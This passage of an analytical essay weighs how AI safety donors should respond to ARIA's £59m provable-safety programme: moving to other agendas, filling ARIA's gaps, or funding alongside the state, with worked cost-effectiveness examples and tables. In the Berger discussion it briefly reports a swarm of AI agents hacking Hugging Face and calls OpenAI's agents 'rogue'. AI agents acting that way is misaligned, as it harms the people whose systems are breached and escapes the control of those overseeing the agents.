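| Rise in the programme's chance | 10 points | 1 point | 0.5m | 2 points |
| Size of the programme | £10m | £4m | 2m | £2m |
| Value of the project per pound | 6 | 3 | 2m | 2 |
| Value of the state's alternative | 1 | 4 | 2m | 5 |
| Value of the donor's alternative | 10 | 30 | 5m | 50 |

With a donor's alternative of 30, the gift still yields 5 million units, but the £100,000 could do 3 million elsewhere.

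The answer would hold even if any one assumption were quite wrong, but several small errors together could change it. For example, if the gift raises the programme's chance by 5 percentage points, the project is worth 4 and the state's alternative is worth 2, the gift yields 1 million units, which is no more than the donor's alternative.

The ten-point rise is the hardest assumption to check. Nobody can observe how likely a programme would have been without the pilot, and the people who ran the pilot have an incentive to think it was decisive. The *Green Book* tells officials to correct for optimism by raising cost estimates and lowering benefit estimates. A donor could reasonably do the same by halving the ten points, which would reduce the gain to 2.5 million units. If approved programmes then paid out only half the time, the gain would fall to 1.25 million. Non-payment is a real risk,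 since British agencies have recently dropped or postponed three announced rounds of AI safety funding.

The gain also depends on which budget would lose the £10m. If ARIA moved the money from its existing work, the state's alternative would be worth about 4 on the earlier estimate, and the gain would fall to 2 million units. If the government raised taxes instead, and a pound left with taxpayers was also worth 1, a 20% cost of taxation would raise the value of the state's alternative only to 1.2, and the gain would be 4.8 million units. So a donor should spend much more effort on finding out where the money would come from than on estimating the cost of taxation.

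### Can outside donors still do two to five times better?

The donor's alternative of 10 is only an illustration. The best-known estimate of what real donors can achieve comes from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2 October 2025). Coefficient said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding.

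Part of the reason is that Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient considers outstanding. For example, it may not be a good match for conservative groups that work on AI policy. Coefficient also admitted to blind spots. It had been slow to increase its funding for technical safety research and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been supporting some.

Many grantees also don't want to depend on one funder. Some want Good Ventures to supply less than half of their income, so a dollar from another donor can let Good Ventures give about a dollar more. If a dollar does 1 unit of good in Good Ventures' marginal grant and m units at the grantee, the outside dollar does m units directly and another m − 1 by moving a Good Ventures dollar to the grantee, for a total of 2m − 1. The outside dollar therefore does twice as much good as a dollar in the marginal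 grant if the grantee is 1.5 times as good as that grant, and five times as much if the grantee is three times as good.

Coefficient's remaining reason was that AI safety as a whole had too little money. It estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to fight climate change, or $9bn to $15bn in 2023. AI safety funding has since grown to about $1.6bn in 2026 on the stricter estimate. The 2023 climate figure is only about six to nine times that amount, so this reason is now much weaker.

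New donors may also have taken some of the best opportunities. Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200m across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation's head of AI safety grantmaking describes giving substantially more, deciding faster and encouraging more ambitious new projects. Both changes should leave fewer obvious gaps for other funders to fill.

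But some funding gaps will last however much Good Ventures spends. A European policy group that wants European funders can't meet that need with more money from California. And a grantee that insists on getting at least half its income elsewhere needs to raise more outside money to accept a larger grant from Good Ventures.

Grants also need people to find and assess them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend or invest tens of billions of dollars within several years but rely on a tiny number of advisers. The staff numbers in *AI safety funder bulletin* support this. Coefficient has 70 people working on AI safety, or one for every $14m it may give in 2026. Longview has 13, or one for every $27m, and the OpenAI Foundation has two, or one for every $125m. A donor who can judge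 a proof system without these funders' help could still find good projects that they have missed, but a donor who relies on Coefficient's recommendations uses some of the same scarce staff time.

The multiple could also stay the same while each dollar does less good. Suppose Good Ventures' last dollar did 4 units of good in 2025 and an outsider's dollar did 12. If the extra funding halves both figures, the outsider's dollar still does three times as much good as Good Ventures', but only 6 units. In the worked example, if the donor's alternative fell from 10 to 5, paying for the verification project directly would gain 1 unit per pound instead of losing 4. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an appeal from August 2026, argues that AI safety deserves a surge in giving now like the one in global health. That may be right, but such a surge would also reduce the good done by the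 next dollar.

Coefficient Giving wants to attract donors and did not publish the calculations behind its estimate of two to five, so the estimate is not a precise measurement. In late 2026 it is probably still realistic for a donor whose nationality or politics makes them useful to a policy group. It is much less convincing for a donor who wants to fund proofs, because mathematicians rarely need a conservative or European funder and Good Ventures doesn't exclude the subject, since Coefficient Giving has supported Theorem, the verification company that later worked with Anthropic.

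### Whose values count?

Anyone who values public spending at 1 and provable safety at 6 is making a moral judgement. A patient waiting for a hip replacement might reverse the numbers. Critics can therefore object that such comparisons impose one donor's ethics on public money, and that elected politicians should decide how to spend it.

Official appraisal depends on moral judgements too. When officials weight benefits by income under the *Green Book*, they divide the national median income by the group's median and raise the result to the power of 1.3. An extra £1 for households on half the national median then counts as about £2.46. GiveWell values each doubling of consumption equally, so it would count the same pound as £2. GiveWell also counts benefits to people in Togo, which the Treasury leaves out unless it is spending foreign aid.

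The Treasury and donors may also value future benefits differently. The UK government discounts most benefits by 3.5% a year at first, and effects on life and health by 1.5%. A life saved in 30 years therefore counts for about 64% of a life saved today. A donor who believes that future lives matter as much as present ones will see more value than the Treasury does in research that takes decades to produce benefits.

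A donor can answer this objection by pointing out that some comparison is unavoidable, because even a donor who refuses to value displaced public spending must decide whether the displacement matters. It is better to make that moral judgement visible. GiveWell (2026) calls its estimates extremely rough, acknowledges that they rest on philosophical values and offers readers a tool for trying different ones. A donor to provable safety could publish the same kind of calculation. If it gives the same answer whether a pound of hospital spending is worth 1 or 4, the ethical disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

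This reply works well for donors deciding how to spend their own money, but less well for those trying to redirect public money. Suppose the government values provable safety at 1 unit per pound and the hospital at 3. Each pound that the donor's campaign moves from the hospital to provable safety then gains 5 units on the donor's scale and loses 2 on the government's. Officials can refuse, but that is a weak safeguard if the same donor pays the experts they rely on for technical advice.

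The objection is much weaker if the project is also worthwhile by the government's standards. A donor who wants ARIA to verify the control software of Britain's power grid can cite what blackouts cost British households. That kind of case would be much harder to make for a proof that mainly benefits people abroad.

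## Should philanthropists stay, fill gaps or move to other agendas?

A philanthropist can respond to ARIA's £59m by moving to safety work that no government supports, funding the parts of provable safety that ARIA leaves out, or adding money to projects the state also funds. In late 2026, donors who think proofs will make advanced AI safer should usually fill gaps, especially those that ARIA's rules create, while donors who doubt this should move to other safety work. Funding alongside the state suits donors with no staff to find projects, provided they don't pay for something the state would have covered.

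### What funders say and do

No large funder of AI safety appears to have said publicly that ARIA's programme changed its grants. When Coefficient Giving explained in September 2026 why it was giving so much more, it cited faster AI progress and a likely wave of new donations, and didn't mention ARIA. This silence is only weak evidence that ARIA had no effect, because foundations rarely announce grants they decide not to make.

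By October 2025 Coefficient Giving had funded Theorem's tools for proving AI-written code correct, but its *Request for Proposals* (2025) didn't make proofs a priority. It offered about $40m for technical safety research in 21 areas, none of which was formal verification or guaranteed-safe AI. The nearest area was "trust from first principles". Coefficient pointed out that people trust nuclear plants and rockets because engineers understand the theory behind them, and it wanted something similar for AI. But it asked for estimates of rare misbehaviour and theories of how models learn, rather than for proofs.

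Every project also had to study large language models or offer insights that might transfer to them, which would have ruled out most work on power grids. ARIA's programme was already under way, so crowding out could explain the omission, but Coefficient gave the simpler reason that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew.

Coefficient has since moved towards mathematical work. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160m, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do "rigorous alignment research". The grant is about twice the cost of ARIA's whole programme. Coefficient also approved $10m to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Rigorous research need not produce machine-checkable proofs, and it is unclear how much of either grant will support them. But the grants make it hard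 to argue that ARIA has driven Coefficient away from mathematical work.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, thinks philanthropy should pay for public goods until governments are ready to regulate. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Berger whether groups such as Redwood Research would exist without donors, and he said they clearly would not. OpenAI had brought in Redwood, a nonprofit, to help investigate how a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026. Berger added that government safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and that regulators could later hire the experts whom philanthropists support now.

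Berger's view explains why donors should act before the state does, but it gives less guidance on what to do once the state has started funding a field, as it has in provable safety.

In autumn 2026 grantmakers also debated how long the private money would last. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter, who would have guessed higher, reported that Claude put the chance at 10%. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth invested in AI. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI systems just when the case for checking them grew stronger.

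Another of Chen's commenters suggested that such a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in that world. This is reassuring if shares fall because AI has stopped improving, but much less so if competition has destroyed the companies' profits while their models keep getting better. ARIA's budget doesn't depend directly on share prices, so it offers some protection, but only until the end of 2027.

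### The case for moving on

The strongest argument for philanthropists to leave provable safety is that the state and the AI companies already pay for much of it, while other safety work has no public sponsor. Berger reasons similarly about American democracy. Coefficient spends some money on the cause but not more, partly because it is less neglected than other problems.

Governments are unlikely ever to fund some kinds of work, such as campaigns pressing them for stricter laws. By one count, the AI industry spent $105m on lobbying the American federal government in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety, spent $310,000. The imbalance has since narrowed a little, because Anthropic has given $20m to a group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. But a donor who believes that companies will adopt safety measures only when the law requires it could still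 reasonably put lobbying ahead of proofs.

*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, an appeal from Coefficient, lists other gaps, including policy advice in countries that safety groups have neglected, better specifications of how AI models should behave, and software to protect AI development from hackers. The British state already funds some work on the last of these, so a donor would have to check each gap for existing public funding.

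Berger also thinks philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical case but lack both majority support among voters and a profitable market. ARIA's current work on cybersecurity doesn't fit, because voters want to avoid blackouts and companies buy security software. Its original plan for gatekeepers, which would stand between the public and the most powerful AI models, fits much better. Berger's test therefore supports moving away from verified firewalls, but perhaps only to another part of provable safety.

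The main objection to moving to other agendas is that work without public money may still have plenty of private money. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352m to technical safety, security and training people for the field, more than four times the total cost of ARIA's programme. A donor who leaves provable safety because of ARIA could easily displace a much larger funder's money.

Some gaps may also need founders more than money. Coefficient Giving's staff say in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that many critical gaps remain because nobody has sent them a good application. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* (2026) aims to recruit founders for problems that "no one owns". A donor who moves into one of these areas will have to find a founder or wait for someone else to find one.

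Leaving is also hard to reverse. If a donor stops supporting a verification team in 2026 and wants to return when ARIA's money runs out, the researchers may have taken other jobs. Small early grants can grow in value. Berger's 2025 letter gives the example of a student side project that received $250,000 from Coefficient in 2019 and became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each. Berger chose a success, and a list of all the small grants from 2019 would look less impressive. Still, the example is a reason to keep a few small grants in provable safety while moving most of the money elsewhere.

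### What ARIA leaves out

Some gaps in ARIA's funding result from its rules, such as those about where a team works. Others exist because ARIA considered the work and decided against it, or hasn't yet decided. A donor can be more confident about filling a gap that comes from a location rule, because a team's location isn't evidence of its quality.

| Gap | Why ARIA leaves it | What a donor could fund |
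|---|---|---|
| Teams outside the UK | Most of the work must normally take place in the UK | Researchers abroad, perhaps working with a British team |
| Cash at the start of a project | ARIA pays after the team has spent the money | A loan for the first few months |
| New doctoral students | The programme ends in 2027 | The later years of a doctorate |
| Small grants to individuals | Its current projects cost millions | A few months of one researcher's time |
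| Gatekeeper systems | ARIA doubts that countries will agree on them in time | A prototype that one company could try |
| Power grids and medical devices | ARIA chose to start with cybersecurity | A specification for one real system |
| Independent criticism | ARIA chooses and pays its own testers | Reviewers who take no money from ARIA |
| Maintenance after 2027 | ARIA has no settled plan | Engineers to look after the most useful tools |

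ARIA normally requires more than half of a project's costs and staff time to be in the UK. It can make an exception if a foreign team would increase the programme's overall impact, but the team must then set out any plans it has for work in Britain. ARIA has funded at least one theory project at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia, so the rule doesn't exclude foreign teams completely. But even an excellent team in Toronto with no British connection would find it much easier to apply elsewhere. For example, Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered grants that could reach $5m or more to applicants anywhere in the world.

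Britain also tries to keep some of the commercial benefit. A foreign company that sells a product based on ARIA-funded inventions must pay a small royalty, and the British government must get a price at least as good as any other customer's. These conditions hardly affect the programme's open-source tools. But a donor who wants poorer countries to adopt a verified product could pay for a royalty-free version, as long as it didn't rely on ARIA-funded inventions.

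ARIA's payment rules create a cheaper gap to fill. ARIA reimburses costs quarterly, once a team can show it has spent the money. A new nonprofit that spends £100,000 a month would have to find £300,000 before it could send its first invoice. ARIA agrees to pay monthly only in exceptional cases. A donor could lend the £300,000 and get it back at the end of the project. If there is a 5% chance that the nonprofit can't repay any of the loan, the expected loss is £15,000. For that expected cost, the donor might enable a team with no savings to accept a public grant of £2.75m, the average for ARIA's cybersecurity projects.

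ARIA may pay for a whole doctorate if the project it funds lasts for most of the doctorate, and it promises to keep paying the student even if it ends the project early. But a student who started in October 2026 has only 15 months before the programme closes, which is less than half of a three- or four-year doctorate. A donor could promise to pay for the remaining years. This would also help with the shortage of trained people, though not until about 2030.

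ARIA left out gatekeepers because Ammann doubts that countries will agree on them in time. A donor who shares that doubt could still fund a prototype, because a single company or country could use a gatekeeper without an international agreement. But ARIA has also stopped expecting companies to hold back dangerous models, so a donor should first find at least one company willing to test the gatekeeper.

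The funding gap for grids and medical devices may be temporary, because Ammann hopes to extend the programme from security software to physical systems as the tools improve. If there is a 30% chance that ARIA opens a suitable call in 2027, a gift to a hospital team today has up to a 30% chance of displacing public money. Most of the gift would still be additional, and the team would be ready to apply if the call opened.

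Independent criticism costs little compared with the money it could influence. ARIA has hired a team to attack the software its grantees verify, but nobody appears to be paying outsiders to ask whether the programme is proving the right things. Parliament and the National Audit Office can examine ARIA's spending, but they are unlikely to judge whether a new branch of mathematics is useful for AI safety. Suppose a review costs £200,000 and the donor's best alternative does 10 units of good per pound. The review would be worth paying for if it led ARIA to move £1m to projects that do over 2 units more good per pound than those it would otherwise have funded.

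Donors are free to pay for a tool's maintenance years in advance. A promise of £40,000 a year for four years is only as reliable as the donor's future wealth, which may depend on AI shares. Giving the full £160,000 at the start would protect the tool's funding if those shares crashed. But the donor couldn't stop paying if nobody used the tool, so this makes sense only for tools that already have users.

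### Is filling gaps worth the effort?

In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for AI safety and similar causes, argued for filling gaps. It said that large funders often set minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, open applications only at certain times or expect a long track record. The fund could instead support a researcher between jobs or an odd project that might embarrass a bigger organisation. It estimated that $1m pays for about 10 person-years of such work.

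The fund also noted that public and company grant schemes are often short-lived, and the history of ARIA's and AISI's later rounds supports this. It hoped that governments would fund more independent researchers within three to five years. AISI has since funded 60 projects, but the grants averaged about £450,000, so someone who needs £30,000 to test an idea still has few places to apply.

Filling small gaps takes a lot of staff time, however. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world assess AI safety grants full time. Hazell spent two and a half years at Coefficient and regularly saw it delay or reject proposals that were probably good enough, mostly because nobody had time to study them. Hazell made the estimate in 20 minutes and it could be fairly inaccurate, but Coefficient also says that a lack of staff time is the main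 thing stopping it from doing more.

Starting a new organisation takes even more staff time per pound than assessing an application. Suppose a grantmaker can place either £20m a year in existing proposals or £5m in organisations that would not otherwise exist. If staff time is the only limit, each pound given to the new organisations must do four times as much good to match the existing proposals. Berger thinks new organisations can be worth the time because they can use much larger grants later. That argument is stronger for a group that could grow to 100 people than for a part-time engineer who maintains a proof checker.

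A donor who fills a gap may also be paying for something the government would eventually have funded. This seems most likely for maintenance, because ARIA has spent millions on tools and would be embarrassed to see them decay. The donor could ask ARIA for its plans and then offer to pay half, but ARIA may have no budget for the programme after 2027, and the engineers who know the tools will start looking for other work well before then. Waiting for an answer could therefore do more harm than displacing government money.

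Another weakness of gap-filling is that almost any project looks neglected if the donor describes it narrowly enough. Even if nobody is funding proofs about insulin pumps in Portugal, for example, a donor still has to show that funding them would do more good than the best alternative.

### Funding alongside the state

A donor with money but no experts can save a lot of work by using the government's assessments. For example, AISI has reviewed the 41 shortlisted proposals that its Alignment Project turned down. Funding all 41 at the average grant would cost about £18m. A philanthropist could ask AISI which of them it would have funded with more money, contact the applicants and make decisions in weeks. But the best candidates may have found other funders, and only some of the projects are likely to involve proofs.

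Sharing a project can also reduce its cost to the donor. ARIA pays universities the full cost of research, including buildings and administration. Coefficient's 2025 call limited such indirect costs to 10% of direct costs. For a project with £100,000 of direct costs and £60,000 of indirect costs, ARIA would pay £160,000, while Coefficient would pay £110,000 and the university would have to find the other £50,000. If ARIA already supports the laboratory, a donor may be able to add a researcher without paying for a new office or finance department.

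But a gift displaces public money if it covers a cost already in an ARIA project's budget, because ARIA reimburses only what the team actually spends. If a donor pays the salary of a £60,000 engineer who is in the budget, ARIA owes the team £60,000 less. ARIA prefers its projects to have a defined scope and doesn't stop other funders from paying for related work, so a donor who hires a second engineer to adapt the tool for hospitals would displace nothing from that contract.

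Donors can also influence which projects ARIA chooses. ARIA doesn't usually require matching money, but it counts a contribution towards the strength of a proposal, so a £200,000 pledge might lead ARIA to choose the donor's favourite team. The pledge would do harm if ARIA would otherwise have picked a better team, so this influence is valuable only if the donor knows something that ARIA's reviewers don't.

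Disagreement between ARIA and philanthropists may even be useful. Coefficient left verification off its list of 21 areas in 2025, while ARIA was spending millions on it. If either has misjudged the subject, the other's grants limit the damage. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* warns that donations from Anthropic's staff could strengthen a single worldview in AI safety, because many of the groups they would support already think as they do. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. A donor who persuades ARIA to copy Coefficient's priorities would make that problem worse.

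The main objection to funding alongside the state is that researchers lose independence. After a quarterly review, ARIA's programme director can change a project's goals or the size of its grant. ARIA can also end a contract because of damage to its own reputation. It may never use that power against a critic, but a researcher whose salary depends on ARIA has a reason to soften any criticism of the programme.

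Joint funds can create a similar conflict with companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the coalition behind the Alignment Project, so a group with METR's policy might have to refuse a grant from the project. A donor with no ties to AI companies could support such a group directly, which is worth more than adding the same money to the joint fund.

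### Why sceptics and believers choose differently

Two donors can agree about displacement and still make opposite decisions. Suppose both think that a gift to a verification team would displace public money 60% of the time, and that ARIA would spend the displaced money on its next verification project. One believes that proofs can make advanced AI safe, and values the team at 15 units of good per pound and ARIA's next project at 12. The other thinks proofs are useful for computer security but won't make advanced AI safe, and values the team at 2 and the project at 1.5.

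The believer values the gift at 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 12, or 13.2 units per pound. The same calculation gives 1.7 for the sceptic. If both could instead fund a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and that gift were worth 8 units per pound after displacement, the believer should still choose the verification team, but the sceptic should choose the testers.

| What happens to ARIA's money | Value to the believer | Value to the sceptic |
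|---|---|---|
| The gift displaces none of it | 15 | 2 |
| 60% chance that it moves to another verification project | 13.2 | 1.7 |
| 60% chance that it moves to unrelated research, worth 1 to both | 6.6 | 1.4 |

The sceptic prefers the testers in every row, so has no need to study ARIA's plans. The believer does need to study them, because the believer's preference changes in the last row. Crowding therefore matters most to donors who already think provable safety is promising.

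Most donors are unsure. If p is the probability that the believer is right, and displaced money would stay in verification, the gift beats the testers when

13.2p + 1.7(1 − p) > 8,

which means that p must be above about 55%. With no displacement at all, the threshold falls to about 46%. So even a 60% chance of displacement makes only a modest difference here, and the donor would learn more by asking whether proofs are likely to work. Experts disagree sharply on that question, as the *Expert Survey* found, so it would be wise to consult several of them.

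People who believe in provable safety also differ about what proofs are for. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a search for technical safety work ambitious enough that it might apply even to AI far more capable than people. A donor with that aim may see little value in a verified firewall but a great deal in gatekeepers. Since ARIA moved towards cybersecurity, this donor has had less reason to fear displacing ARIA's money, while a donor who mainly wants to protect hospitals from hackers has had more, because ARIA now funds software for that purpose.

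The division isn't exact, because a sandbox that reliably contains an AI agent could interest both donors. ARIA's eight new projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, so the donors would need to look at what each team plans to prove.

### When each course is best

A donor can split their money between these options. Someone with £1m could give most of it to a group that tests AI models, lend part of the rest to a new verification team and pay for a review of ARIA's programme. The table shows when the next pound should go to each option.

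| Course | Best when | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Move to other agendas | The donor doubts that proofs will make advanced AI safer, and has found good work that neither the state nor Coefficient would fund | Large private funders already support the new work, or nobody is available to do it |
| Fill gaps in provable safety | The donor believes in proofs, a capable team exists, and ARIA's rules or closing date keep it from paying | ARIA rejected the work for good reasons, or would soon have paid for it |
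| Fund alongside the state | The donor trusts the public reviewers, has few staff and pays for work outside the public contract | The gift covers costs the state would have reimbursed, or the recipient needs to criticise the state |
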